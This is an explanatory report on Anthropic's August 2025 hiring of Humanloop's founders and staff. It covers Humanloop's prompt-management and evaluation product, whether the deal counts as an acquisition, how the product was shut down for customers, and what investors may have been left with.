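# Anthropic's hiring of Humanloop's founders and staff in August 2025

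## What Humanloop was and what its product did

Humanloop was a London startup that sold software for testing and managing applications built on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to an input. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, hired Humanloop's three active co-founders and about a dozen engineers and researchers, as Bellan reported in the TechCrunch article *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up* (2025). Humanloop shut down its product the following month.

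The technology industry has several names for deals like this. An acqui-hire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. In a reverse acqui-hire, a firm hires a company's founders and much of its team without buying the company. A license-and-hire deal is a reverse acqui-hire in which the firm also pays to license the company's technology.

### From labelling data to managing prompts

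Humanloop started in 2020 as a spinout of University College London (UCL) with five co-founders. Raza Habib and Peter Hayes were PhD students at UCL, and Jordan Burgess was a machine learning engineer who had worked at Amazon and at Bloomsbury AI, an earlier UCL spinout. The other two were professors David Barber, who directed UCL's AI Centre, and Emine Yilmaz, an expert in intelligent sampling. Index Ventures' *Humanloop launches a suite of tools to help humans 'teach' AI algorithms* describes both professors as Habib's academic supervisors and Barber as the company's chief research officer. Humanloop's website later listed only Habib (chief executive), Hayes (technology) and Burgess (product) as founders and moved the professors to "Investors & Advisors", which is probably why the press in 2025 wrote of three co-founders.

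Humanloop's first product used a method called active learning to reduce the labelling needed to train a model, and had little to do with LLMs as people now use them. In 2020 a business that wanted software to sort its support tickets usually had to pay people to label thousands of old tickets for a model to learn from. With Humanloop, a person labelled a handful of tickets and the model trained on those. The software then picked out the unlabelled tickets that would improve the model most, typically those where its prediction was least certain, for the person to label next. The model retrained and the cycle repeated, so people didn't have to label hundreds of near-identical password requests. In their launch text on Product Hunt, the founders said early customers used the tool to route support tickets, analyse Twitter data and moderate user content. UCLB's *Humanloop raises funding to teach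 AI to learn from humans faster* (2020), an announcement from the university's commercialisation company, claimed that the method needed ten times less human training than existing systems, but cited no experiment for the figure.

In July 2022 Humanloop publicised a second labelling tool, Programmatic. A lawyer or doctor wrote a few simple rules, and the software applied them across a large data set. UKTN (2022) reported that over 30 companies used it.

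By then the need for labels was already shrinking. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often learn a task from a few examples in its input. In a 2023 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Building the Foundation Model Ops Platform*, Habib recalled that he had seen where this was heading but that it "still didn't feel practical" until InstructGPT, OpenAI's early-2022 work on training models to follow instructions. Active learning also had a commercial weakness, because customers wanted to plug in their own models and Habib found it very hard to build a general product that allowed this.

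Before committing to the new idea, the founders gave themselves two weeks to find ten companies that would pay to be development partners for a tool for writing and evaluating prompts. They had ten on the second day. These companies were already using a combination of spreadsheets, analytics dashboards and OpenAI's test page to keep track of their prompts. But Habib told his investors that perhaps only three or four hundred companies in the world might need such a product. He told Latent Space that the new buyers, engineers focused on the end product, were better customers than the machine learning specialists Humanloop had served before, who tended to want to build everything themselves.

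Habib said the switch happened "a little over a year" before the interview, which puts it around the middle of 2022. The founders seem to have been leaving the labelling business at about the time the press was reporting on Programmatic.

To use Humanloop's first LLM product, a developer replaced the line of code that called OpenAI's model with a call to Humanloop, which recorded each input and output and any user feedback. In the launch post, *Announcing*, Habib wrote that customers could also compare several prompts in live use, with an algorithm that learned which one users liked best, and could fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own data. Testing prompts before release came later, and was still in private trials when Habib spoke to Latent Space. By the full commercial launch, he was calling the product an "evals-platform". An eval is a repeatable test that scores a model's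 or application's outputs on a set of cases.

### Funding and customers

Bellan, citing the data firm PitchBook, reports that Humanloop raised $7.91 million in two seed rounds led by the venture capital firm Index Ventures and Y Combinator, the American startup programme that Humanloop joined in summer 2020. In *Humanloop is moving to General Availability*, Habib gave the company's own total as $8 million, most likely the same sum rounded up.

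One of the two rounds is almost certainly the $2.6 million reported in Tech.eu's *Index Ventures backs Humanloop with $2.6 million to help humans teach AI* (2022). Index led it, and Y Combinator, LocalGlobe and Albion took part. That leaves about $5.3 million for the other round, presumably the one that Y Combinator led. Habib lists YC Continuity, Y Combinator's follow-on fund, first among the backers. This would fit a later and larger round, but that is an inference.

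The UCL Technology Fund had invested even earlier. UCLB announced that investment on 29 July 2020 without giving an amount, and AlbionVC's *Building Europe's most exciting AI company with Raza Habib, CEO Humanloop* calls it "proof of concept" funding that preceded Y Combinator's. AlbionVC manages the fund, so the "Albion" in the 2022 round may be the same investor. PitchBook's two rounds may exclude the 2020 investment or include it in the first. It was probably small next to the rest. Individual backers included Olivier Pomel of the monitoring company Datadog, Calvin French-Owen of Segment, Wade Foster of Zapier and Matt Robinson of GoCardless.

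The customers that Humanloop named most often were Duolingo (language lessons), Gusto (payroll) and Vanta (security compliance). Habib wrote that linguists at Duolingo refined the prompts themselves and that Gusto's customer support team contributed to evaluations. He also quoted a director at Dixa, a customer service software company, who said that his team evaluated every new model in Humanloop before deciding to deploy it. Humanloop chose these examples itself, and a somewhat more independent account comes from Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Habib in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great AI Implementation with Raza Habib of Humanloop* and disclosed that he was a customer. Labenz had wanted a neutral place to try models from OpenAI and its rivals, including Claude, with a lasting record of what his colleagues had tried. He was an early customer who came to Humanloop more to organize prompts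 than to measure their performance, and he had not yet used the experiments or the feedback tools.

### How the product worked

Humanloop designed its product around three difficulties with LLM applications. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so the usual software test, which checks for one exact result, is often useless. Much of an application's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the written instructions it sends to the model, and a small change in wording can greatly alter the output. The people who know what a good answer looks like are often lawyers, teachers or support staff who do not write code.

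Humanloop's product began with prompt management: storing, versioning and releasing prompts much as software teams version code. Humanloop's documentation page *Prompts* defines a prompt as a template with blanks for details such as the customer's question, together with the choice of model, settings such as temperature (which controls how much the output varies), and any tools the model may use. A change to any of these created a new version. The values for the blanks were stored separately, in the logs, so a team could run two versions on identical inputs and attribute any difference beyond chance variation to the prompt or its settings.

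The next step was to build a test dataset. Each entry held an input and, optionally, a target such as the correct answer. A team could upload entries from a spreadsheet file or take them from real use.

To run an evaluation, the software produced an output for every entry and passed each one to one or more evaluators, which are functions that return a judgement. Humanloop's *Evaluators* describes three sources of judgement:

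- Code applied fixed rules, for example on cost, speed or the format of a reply. This was fast and cheap. Humanloop's worked example checks that a prompt for sorting questions by product feature has picked a feature from an approved list and has not made one up.
- A second language model could judge qualities such as tone or factual accuracy, for a fraction of what a person costs. Such a judge can itself be wrong, and customers could run evaluators on other evaluators.
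- Human reviewers, either end users or in-house experts, were the slowest and dearest source, and the most reliable.

The software then combined the judgements into an overall score for each version.

An example shows what that score can hide. Suppose an online shop tests two versions of a customer-support prompt on the same 100 past questions, 20 of them about refunds. Reviewers mark each reply as acceptable or not.

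| Acceptable replies | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund questions (20) | 18 | 12 |
| Other questions (80) | 64 | 75 |
| All questions (100) | 82 | 87 |

Version B has the better average, but it gets 40% of the refund questions wrong, against 10% for version A. Which version is better depends on what customers ask. If half the questions were about refunds, version A would answer about 85% acceptably and version B about 77%. Version A is ahead once refunds pass roughly 31% of the total. A wrong promise about money may also cost the shop more than a clumsy answer about delivery times. A five-point gap on 100 questions could easily be luck, while the refund gap, even on 20 questions, is harder to attribute to chance. A sensible team would add more refund cases, score them separately, and perhaps write a code evaluator that flags any reply offering a refund outside the shop's time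 limit. Someone has to think of separating the refund questions before the software can count them that way.

Suppose the shop writes a version C that keeps B's gains and handles refunds properly. The team would release it using environments, Humanloop's term for labels such as "staging" and "production" that point to a particular version. The shop's application fetches whichever version has the production label. Moving that label to version C changes the live product without a code change, and moving it back undoes the release. A support manager could therefore fix a prompt without waiting for the engineers' next software update.

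Once version C was live, Humanloop's observability tools recorded what the application sent and received so that people could find and trace failures. Humanloop's integration documentation describes two ways to do this. The application could send each request through Humanloop's servers, which passed it to the model provider and logged the result. Humanloop recommended this easier method to most teams, but it added a slight delay and made the application depend on Humanloop to work. Alternatively, the application could call the provider directly and send Humanloop a copy afterwards, which took more programming. For applications with several steps, such as an agent that searches a database and then drafts a reply, the logs covered every step, so an engineer could see which one had failed.

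Evaluators could also run on these live logs and trigger an alert when quality dropped. Unlike in testing, they had no correct answers to compare outputs with, so user feedback provided some of the missing information. Habib told Latent Space that few people click a thumbs-up button, and that what users do with an output is often more informative. Sudowrite, which makes a writing assistant for novelists, tracked whether authors accepted a suggestion, asked for another or rewrote it. When users edited a draft before sending it, as with sales emails, the edited text was also useful for fine-tuning.

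The last step was to use the logs to extend the dataset. Humanloop's *Create a Dataset from existing Logs* explains how to filter the logs, for instance by prompt version, and add the interesting ones to a dataset. If the shop's version C mishandled a refund on an order paid for partly with a gift card, a case nobody had thought to include in the original 100, the team could add that conversation to the test set with the correct answer, and every later version would be tested on it before release.

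## The terms: who moved, what was not bought, and whether it was an acquisition

### From the July email to the August announcement

About four weeks before Anthropic confirmed the hiring, Humanloop told its customers that it was closing its product. BillinghamJ, a customer, posted the company's email on the technology forum Hacker News around 17 July 2025, in *Tell HN*. Humanloop wrote that it had "entered into a process to be acquired" and had decided, as part of this process, to close its platform on 8 September. It described the acquisition as "yet to be formally announced" and did not name the buyer. The email is very likely genuine, because Sifted's *Anthropic hires cofounders of AI startup HumanLoop* (2025) quotes the same phrases from a copy its reporter had seen.

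Humanloop stopped billing customers on 30 July. On Wednesday 13 August, Anthropic confirmed to Sifted that it had hired the three active co-founders and most of their team. (City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* dates Sifted's story to the Tuesday, probably by mistake.)

Humanloop's own two statements that day do not match. The founders announced on its homepage that the team was "joining Anthropic". In the changelog, where it listed product updates, Humanloop (2025) began a notice to customers with "Following our acquisition".

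### How many people moved

All three founders went to Anthropic, where Habib became a member of the technical staff, according to BusinessCloud. Reports differ on how many of their colleagues joined them. Sifted reported that Anthropic hired "around 10 or so" Humanloop employees, but did not make clear whether that included the founders. Bellan reported in TechCrunch that it hired about a dozen in addition to the founders.

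| Count | Hired besides the founders | Total hired |
|---|---|---|
| Sifted, if its ten include the founders | about 7 | about 10 |
| Sifted, if its ten exclude the founders | about 10 | about 13 |
| TechCrunch | about 12 | about 15 |

The middle row is probably the better reading of Sifted, which also reported that Anthropic had taken the founders "as well as most of" a team of a dozen or so engineers and researchers. Ten out of twelve fits "most" better than seven, which is just over half. Sifted and TechCrunch still differ by two people, perhaps because one reporter counted the people hired and the other counted the team they came from.

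Y Combinator's directory entry, *Humanloop*, lists a team of 14. That figure is undated, but it fits a total of 13 slightly better than one of 15. Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion* also gives a dozen besides the founders, but it draws on TechCrunch, so it is not a separate count. A fair estimate is that Anthropic hired 13 to 15 people, which would be nearly everyone at the company. None of these reporters named any recruit other than the founders, and BusinessCloud's writer did not know whether Anthropic had left any staff behind.

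### What Anthropic disclosed about the terms

Anthropic's only statement about the terms was that it had not acquired Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. A software company's assets would normally include its equipment, cash and customer contracts, and its intellectual property would include its code and brand. If the statement is accurate, Anthropic did not own the product the team had spent three years building, and would have had to write any similar tool from scratch or get permission to reuse the old one.

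Neither company disclosed a price, the recruits' pay, any shares they received in Anthropic, or whether Anthropic paid Humanloop itself. Whether it paid Humanloop matters most for deciding what kind of deal it was. A company can pay a startup without buying any part of it, either for a licence, as in a license-and-hire deal, or for a promise not to sue over the loss of the staff. Anthropic denied buying the intellectual property, but that doesn't rule out either kind of payment.

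Most of the money in a deal like this may go to the people who move. Sifted had reported that Anthropic was offering AI engineers in London up to £340,000 a year. If 13 recruits all earned that much, which is unlikely, their salaries would total about £4.4 million a year (roughly $6 million at the time), or about three-quarters of all the money Humanloop had raised.

Shares could be worth far more. BusinessCloud notes that investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion earlier in 2025. At that valuation, 0.01% of the company was worth $6.15 million. These sums only indicate scale, since nobody has published what the recruits received, but Anthropic could have paid a great deal for the team without paying anything for the company. The difference matters to a startup's investors, who have a claim on money paid to the company but not on its employees' salaries from a new employer.

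### The dispute over the word "acquisition"

Humanloop described the deal as an acquisition when writing to customers in July and again in August. Y Combinator also lists the company as "Acquired", without naming a buyer or a price. Anthropic denied that it was an acquisition, and Sifted's reporting also suggests it was not.

The denial covers Humanloop's assets but does not rule out a purchase of its shares. A company is usually bought in one of these two ways. When a buyer purchases the shares, the company still owns its assets, so a firm that had bought all of Humanloop's shares could say, in a strict legal sense, that it had not itself acquired the assets. Most readers would find that misleading, but companies choose such words with care.

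The evidence against a share purchase therefore rests mainly on Sifted, which reported that Anthropic "has not acquired the company or its intellectual property". Sifted wrote that it "can confirm" this but did not identify its source. City AM attributes the same statement to Anthropic, but its article relies on Sifted's and may have assumed that Anthropic was the source.

There is some reason to trust Sifted on this point, because the same article explains the difference between acqui-hires and reverse acqui-hires and applies it to other deals. It says Microsoft "poached" the co-founders of the video company Haiper, while Salesforce "acquired" the startup Convergence. A reporter this careful about the distinction is unlikely to have missed a share purchase, though a source could have misled them.

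Three explanations could reconcile Humanloop's wording with all this.

The first is that a planned purchase turned into a hire. In business, "a process" often means the negotiations to sell a company, and the July email reads like it describes a sale that had not yet closed. The parties then had about four weeks to change its form. Anthropic would have had ordinary reasons to prefer hiring, since buying a company's shares means taking on its debts, contracts and legal disputes. As Mind the Product points out, hiring a team avoids much of the scrutiny and legal work of a full acquisition.

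If the plan did change, it probably changed less than the wording suggests. Humanloop had already decided by mid-July to close the product and delete its customers' data, and the closing date was still 8 September when Anthropic came forward. The July buyer evidently did not want a running business. The plan would then have changed from buying the company for its staff to hiring the staff without the company, which would have made little difference to customers. The email did not name the buyer, so it may have been a firm other than Anthropic, but the unchanged closing date makes a single continuous plan more likely. The changelog is the main weakness of this explanation. Humanloop should have known by 13 August that no purchase had taken place, so this explanation works only if the changelog kept a phrase from an earlier draft.

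The second explanation is that Humanloop used the word loosely, as much of the press did. Tech.co's *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy* reported Anthropic's denial despite its headline. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) called the company "effectively acquired" and then explained that its assets "were not technically acquired". Mind the Product used the term acqui-hire and gave Google's purchase of DeepMind as another example, although Google bought DeepMind outright. BusinessCloud's writer admitted that he or she had at first thought Anthropic had bought Humanloop.

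Y Combinator's "Acquired" label is weak evidence, for a similar reason. Its directory has a few broad categories, essentially active, public, acquired and inactive. A startup whose whole team has joined a larger firm fits none of them well, and "Acquired" is the most flattering.

Loose usage easily explains the changelog. It explains the July email less convincingly, because there Humanloop described in some detail a process, a pending announcement and a decision that followed from them. In more public statements on LinkedIn, founders Habib and Burgess both wrote that the team was "joining Anthropic", and neither mentioned an acquisition. AlbionVC's *portfolio news* likewise uses "joins" in its heading and "hired" in its text, but the text repeats Sifted's opening sentence, so it is weak evidence of what this investor knew.

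The third explanation is that Anthropic paid Humanloop something it did not disclose, and that the founders thought of the arrangement as a sale. If investors received money and the team moved together, "our acquisition" would be a natural description, whatever the contracts said. There is no direct evidence for or against such a payment, since Anthropic denied only that it had bought particular things.

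These explanations are compatible, and the most likely account combines the first two. Humanloop probably entered what everyone involved called acquisition talks, which ended in a hire, and kept using the word "acquisition" with its customers. The evidence is good enough to reject a purchase of the product or its code, unless Anthropic's statement was false, and it makes a purchase of the shares unlikely. It does not establish whether Anthropic paid Humanloop anything, such as for a licence or a release from legal claims.

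### Where the answer might be on file

Company filings could settle some of this, but they are less useful for Humanloop than for an ordinary British firm because of its structure. Its website named the business as Humanloop, Inc., an American form of company name, and Y Combinator gives its location as San Francisco. British startups that join Y Combinator commonly set up an American parent company, often in Delaware, with the London operation as a subsidiary. Delaware does not make private companies publish their accounts or lists of shareholders. If Humanloop was organised this way, a sale of the parent's shares could have left little trace in public records. A UK subsidiary would have to report a change of directors or a winding-up to Companies House, the British company register. But small companies could leave out of the public file their profit and loss account, where a licence fee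 would be most visible.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public, might also show whether the deal was an acquisition. American accounting rules require a company to describe the businesses it has bought if the purchases are material, meaning large enough to matter to an investor. Humanloop would almost certainly not be material for a company of Anthropic's size, so its absence from the filing's accounting notes would not rule out an acquisition.

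A more promising part of any such filing is the list, required by American rules, of shares the company has issued privately in the previous three years. It includes shares given as payment for another business, even in a small deal. If Anthropic paid Humanloop's owners in shares in August 2025, those shares would belong on the list. However, companies often group several small deals into one line without naming the sellers, and a cash payment would not appear at all.

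The accounts of Humanloop's investors are another possible source of evidence about a payment. Albion Technology & General VCT is a listed trust managed by Albion Capital, the firm behind AlbionVC. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 December 2025* lists the trust's holdings at the end of the year and the investments it sold or wrote off during 2025, and Humanloop is in neither list. The trust probably had no stake, and AlbionVC's investment would have come from another of its funds, such as the UCL Technology Fund, so the accounts offer no evidence for or against a payment.

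Mergr, a database of company deals, evidently did not count the Humanloop hiring as an acquisition. Its entry *Anthropic Acquires Bun* dates Anthropic's purchase of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, to 2 December 2025, four months after the hiring. The entry calls the purchase Anthropic's first transaction in the software sector and its first in the United States. Databases of this kind depend largely on what companies announce, though, so Mergr may have had no more information than the newspapers did.

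### When hiring a team counts as a merger in UK law

British merger law can apply even when nobody buys a company. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger takes place when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, applied this to a hiring deal in September 2024. Microsoft had recruited almost all the staff of the AI company Inflection, including two of its co-founders, and had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA decided that the team, its know-how and the licence amounted to at least part of Inflection's business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. A deal must also meet one of three size tests, whose current thresholds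 have applied since January 2025. The first requires the target to have UK turnover above £100 million. The second requires the two parties together to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share and at least one party having UK turnover above £10 million. The third requires one party to have both a 33% share and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other to have a connection to the UK. Humanloop, with its small team and modest funding, surely fell far short of the first test. Anthropic is very unlikely to have met the third, because its British sales were still small. The second would have depended on whether the CMA treated both companies as suppliers of the same thing, such as tools for testing prompts, and the CMA has wide discretion in defining such a category. The argument that an enterprise changed hands also looks weaker for Humanloop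 than for Inflection, because Anthropic hired the people without buying the technology, and the product closed. A licence, if there was one, would make the two cases more alike.

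## What customers and investors were left with

### How the product closed

After Humanloop's email of 17 July 2025, customers had 53 days, during the summer holidays, to choose a replacement, move to it and test it before the closure on 8 September. Anyone who missed the email and learned of the closure from the public notice of 13 August had 26 days. Humanloop wrote in its migration guide that it had tried to give as much notice as possible "whilst working through legal constraints", so the negotiations may have limited how early it could tell customers.

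Billing stopped on 30 July, so customers who paid monthly could use the product free for its last 40 days. Annual subscribers had already paid for months they would not get. Humanloop told them in its changelog that staff would contact them about prorated refunds, but it did not publish the date from which it would calculate them. On a $12,000 plan for the calendar year, the refund would be about $3,750 counting from the closure, or about $5,060 counting from 30 July, which would have treated annual and monthly customers alike. Prepaid credits were to end on the closing date, and the guide contains no promise to refund them.

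Humanloop was to switch off its website and its API, which customers' software used to communicate with it, on 8 September. The effect on customers who had not moved by then depended on how their applications used Humanloop. An application that sent its requests through Humanloop's servers would stop getting answers from the language model. One that called the model provider directly would keep working and lose only its logging, unless it also fetched its prompts from Humanloop. The online shop imagined earlier did fetch its prompts from Humanloop, so it would have needed to store them somewhere else.

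Humanloop then planned to delete everything. The date in the guide was 8 September, while in the July email that BillinghamJ posted, Humanloop said it would clear its servers and backups "soon after" the closure. Deletion had one advantage for customers, because logs often contain private messages from their own users, and few businesses would have wanted those to end up with a company that sells a language model.

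### What customers could take with them

Humanloop wrote a free tool that downloaded a customer's data as JSON and JSONL files, plain-text formats that most software can read. The company warned that customers might need to restructure the data for their next product. The left column below follows Humanloop's list of what the tool exported, and the right column is an estimate of the work that remained.

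| Exported | Work left for the customer |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, datasets, evaluators, agents and multi-step flows, with every past version | Convert them to the new product's format |
| Records of which version was live in which environment | Set up the environments again and connect the application to them |
| Logs of live use | Load them into a new observability tool, or keep them as an archive |
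| Evaluation results and statistics | Run the tests again to get comparable scores |

The last row may have taken more work than it seems to. An exported evaluator is only a set of instructions, so the customer still needed software to run it. If the evaluator used a second language model as a judge, changing that model or its settings could change the scores even if the application stayed the same. A careful team would have retested its existing prompt on the new platform before comparing new versions with it. Humanloop listed account settings among the things it would delete but not among those customers could export, so customers probably had to set up their colleagues' access by hand.

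Running the export tool also took some technical skill, because it required an API key, Git (a program for copying and tracking code) and a recent version of the Python programming language. Humanloop had sold its product partly as a way for linguists and support staff to edit prompts without an engineer, but many of them would have needed one to export their prompts. Customers with more than a million logs had to ask Humanloop for a custom export.

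Humanloop advised customers to export their data immediately, check it, choose a new platform, test it with a small part of the data and finish moving before the deadline. This was sensible, but anyone who kept using the product after exporting would have needed a second export for the newer logs. Within about two days of BillinghamJ's post, people from the competitors Agenta, LangWatch, PromptLayer and Orq.ai had replied offering to help customers move.

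### How each kind of deal pays shareholders

Nobody has reported a payment to Humanloop's shareholders, so the return on the $7.91 million they invested is unknown.

When one company buys another, it pays the shareholders for their shares. Founders, employees and investors all receive money in proportion to what they hold (Hutchinson, 2026, *The Rise of the Pracquisition*). Venture investors usually have extra protection, called a liquidation preference. The most common kind entitles them to get back the amount they invested before ordinary shareholders receive anything, according to *Liquidation Preference Matters*, a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. If their percentage of the price would be worth more, they can take that instead.

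In a license-and-hire deal, which Hutchinson calls a "pracquisition", the fee goes to the startup, which keeps the same owners and can pay them the money as a dividend or by buying back their shares. In a plain hire, the startup receives nothing. Its shareholders still own a company, but one without its staff, and could recover only any cash left after debts and whatever the code and brand could be sold for.

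Suppose investors put $6 million into a startup for 40% of its shares, and its founders and staff own the other 60%. A larger company is willing to spend $20 million to get the team. If it licenses the technology, it will pay $7 million for the licence and $13 million to the recruits. Leaving out tax, debts and the startup's own cash, the money divides like this:

| Deal | To investors | To founders and staff as shareholders | To recruits as pay |
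|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $8m | $12m | nothing |
| License-and-hire, preference applies | $6m | $1m | $13m |
| License-and-hire, preference does not apply | $2.8m | $4.2m | $13m |
| Plain hire | nothing | nothing | $20m |

The buyer spends the same amount in every case, but the investors' result ranges from a $2 million profit to a total loss. The two middle rows differ because a preference written for the sale of a company may not cover a licence. Hutchinson expects investors to ask for contracts that treat such a deal as a sale. An employee who owns shares but gets no job offer is in much the same position as the investors.

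Hutchinson argues that a buyer that mainly wants the people still pays for a licence because the fee buys off legal claims. A startup's directors have a duty to the company, and investors could sue founders who negotiated good jobs for themselves while emptying it. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a licence and another $30 million for a waiver of legal rights over the mass hiring. In *No Exit*, Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025) similarly regard the licence fee as really a way to pay off the venture investors, a view Fridman (2026) quotes in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*.

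Anthropic could easily have afforded to do the same for Humanloop's investors. It had raised $3.5 billion earlier in 2025, according to BusinessCloud, and repaying everything Humanloop had raised would have cost about 0.2% of that. But Anthropic may have had less reason to pay, because suing over such a small investment could cost the investors more than they stood to recover.

### Windsurf and Character.AI

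Investors did well from two larger deals of this type, both made by Google. In one of them, in July 2025, Google hired senior staff from Windsurf, which made AI software for programmers. Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal to advance AI coding ambitions* (2025) cites a source as saying that Google was paying $2.4 billion in licence fees and taking no stake. According to Reuters, Windsurf had raised $243 million, about a tenth of the fee, and its investors were to receive cash from the fee and keep their shares. The Batch's *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that Cognition, another AI coding company, announced three days later that it had bought what remained of Windsurf. Humanloop, by contrast, emailed its customers about closing that same week.

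Character.AI, which makes chatbots that imitate characters, received $2.7 billion from Google in August 2024. Its investors were to get $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price at the last funding round, according to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) described this as a buyout of the existing investors' shares, and EM360Tech reports that the company then divided its ownership among its employees. About 100 of its roughly 130 employees had stayed to run the chatbots, whereas Humanloop had almost nobody left and no product to run.

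Investors do not always profit from large license-and-hire deals. When Amazon hired the founders and much of the engineering team of Adept, another AI startup, in June 2024, Adept's investors got back only the $414 million they had put in, according to Hutchinson.

These cases are a poor guide to what Humanloop's investors received. Journalists had good reason to pursue payments of $2 billion or more, but a licence fee of a few million dollars could easily have gone unreported, so the lack of any report is only weak evidence that Anthropic paid nothing.

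### How investors and critics reacted

The investors who commented publicly were friendly. BusinessCloud quotes David Grimm, a partner at AlbionVC, who congratulated the founders on LinkedIn, said it had been a privilege to support them and looked forward to what they would build at Anthropic. Y Combinator reposted the company's announcement. BusinessCloud's writer looked for signs of unhappy investors and found none.

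Grimm may have been pleased because his firm made money, but he had other reasons to be gracious. Venture investors expect many of their seed investments to fail, and a founder who leaves on good terms may come back to them with another company. Hutchinson also argues that these deals hurt later investors most, because they invest more money at higher valuations. Humanloop had raised only seed rounds.

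In BusinessCloud's article, Edmund Humenberger, chief executive of Synbiotic EDA, called the news bad for investors who had backed AI startups and "now own an empty shell". Jonathan Conway, chief technology officer of Kanexa, thought the trend would make it harder for founders to raise money. BusinessCloud does not describe either man as an investor in Humanloop, so their comments about this type of deal are not evidence that Humanloop's shareholders lost money.

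Their concern is reasonable all the same. An investor in a startup accepts a high risk of failure in return for a share of any success, and a plain hire lets the founders collect the reward for success without sharing it. Fridman extends the argument to employees, who often accept shares in place of some salary. If the founders can leave with a chosen few and make everyone else's shares worthless, both investors and recruits have a reason to demand better terms or stay away. Hutchinson suggests several protections that investors might negotiate:

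- a liquidation preference of more than the amount invested
- a right to veto any transaction with the effect of a sale
- a right to hold an auction for the company when someone proposes such a deal
- a share of the founders' future earnings, as a talent agent takes from an actor

She admits that investors rarely get such veto rights, and that even a preference of twice their investment would be less than they normally hope for.

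Kevin Kwok makes the best case for these deals in *The HALO Effect*, an essay published on kwokchain a month before the Humanloop announcement. ("HALO" stands for "hire and license out".) Kwok argues that nobody can or should stop people from choosing where they work, so without a license-and-hire deal, a larger company would often just poach the team. A licence fee at least gives some of the money to investors and the employees who stay. He also thinks that old code loses value quickly in AI and that the people who wrote it are worth more. On that view, the company left behind at Humanloop would have been worth little, even though it apparently still owned the product. Kwok adds that investors already pay high prices for new AI laboratories partly because they expect a larger company to want the team if the business fails. The prospect of such a deal could therefore make fundraising easier,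 contrary to Conway's prediction.

However, Kwok's defence depends on the fee. He wrote that the deals made so far had treated investors and remaining employees as if the company had been sold, and he wanted standard contracts to guarantee this. If Anthropic paid Humanloop a reasonable sum, his argument applies and the payment is enough to explain Grimm's good humour. If it paid nothing, this was the plain poaching that Kwok considers worse, and Humenberger's description of an "empty shell" is about right.

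### Whether any investor published a return

No investor appears to have published what it received. Venture firms usually report the results of individual investments only to their own investors. AlbionVC mentioned the hiring in its portfolio news without giving a figure.

AlbionVC's early money came through the private UCL Technology Fund. The accounts of Albion Enterprise VCT, a second listed Albion trust, are no more helpful than those of Albion Technology & General VCT. Its *Half-yearly Financial Report* for the six months to 30 September 2025 lists more than 70 holdings and everything the trust sold, and Humanloop is in neither list. The lists include holdings written down to zero and a disposal that brought in nothing, so even a worthless stake in Humanloop would probably have appeared, and the trust almost certainly never had one.

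The university's reports do not supply the missing information either. The impact report UCLB (2025) released in March 2025 covers the year to July 2024, before the deal. UCLB's *Our global impact*, the web page introducing the 2026 report, gives examples of successful research ventures but does not mention Humanloop.

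## Why Anthropic wanted the team

### What the two sides said

Anthropic's explanation for the hiring was a single sentence from Brad Abrams, who led product work on its API. He told Sifted that the team's "proven experience in AI tooling and evaluation" would be invaluable to Anthropic's work on AI safety and on building useful systems. Habib said that Humanloop had always made tools to help developers build AI applications "safely and effectively", and that Anthropic's commitment to safety research matched this vision. According to Bowden, the founders wrote on Humanloop's homepage that they wanted AI to spread safely and quickly, and that Anthropic was the ideal place to have more effect.

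Bellan described Anthropic's hiring in TechCrunch as part of "a push to strengthen its enterprise strategy" but cited nobody at the company for this, and neither Abrams nor Habib mentioned enterprise customers. Anthropic offered a comment from Abrams, who ran the product closest to Humanloop's own, rather than from a safety researcher, which gives Bellan's reading some support. But the press office may simply have picked the manager who knew the new recruits best.

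### The case for an enterprise motive

A business that lets a language model answer its customers needs to know how often the answers are wrong and to notice when they get worse. It may also have to show an auditor what it checked. Humanloop's staff had spent three years building tools for this. Humanloop argued in its sales material that evals separated successful AI products from "projects that stall as demos". Its tools let programmers run evals automatically as part of releasing new code. The profile site YesPress reports that Gusto used Humanloop to test changes to its support agent on past questions, and that the share of requests the agent handled without a person rose from 10% to 30%. YesPress gives no source for these figures and is wrong about other things, so they only illustrate what such tools might achieve.

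Anthropic had a financial interest in the problem, because it charges API customers mainly by the amount of text Claude reads and writes. A trial that handles 50 support questions a day earns Anthropic about a thousandth of what a live service handling 50,000 would. If companies abandon trials because they can't tell whether the answers are good enough, better testing tools should increase Claude sales.

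New models create a similar problem. *Raza Habib*, a profile on the website of AI Engineer, a conference series for AI developers, describes Habib's advice to keep a fixed set of tests and rerun them whenever a prompt or model changes. Customers who might otherwise stay on an old Claude model for months could use such tests to check a new one in a day or two and switch to it. The same tests would make it easier to leave for OpenAI, and Humanloop had deliberately worked with every major provider. Anthropic had much less reason to want the part of the product that helped customers switch providers.

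Anthropic already had some tools for writing and testing prompts. In June 2024 it published a guide to writing evals. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog, in *Claude*, that the guide included code for several methods, among them using a second model as a judge. The next month Anthropic added a testing tool to its developer console, the website where programmers try out and configure Claude. Anthropic's *Evaluate prompts in the developer console* (2024) explains that Claude could write the test cases, or a developer could upload them from a spreadsheet file. The console then ran a prompt on every case and showed the results of two or more prompts side by side, and experts could grade the replies from one to five. In March 2025 Anthropic redesigned the console, with a Workbench for writing prompts and a way for colleagues to share them.

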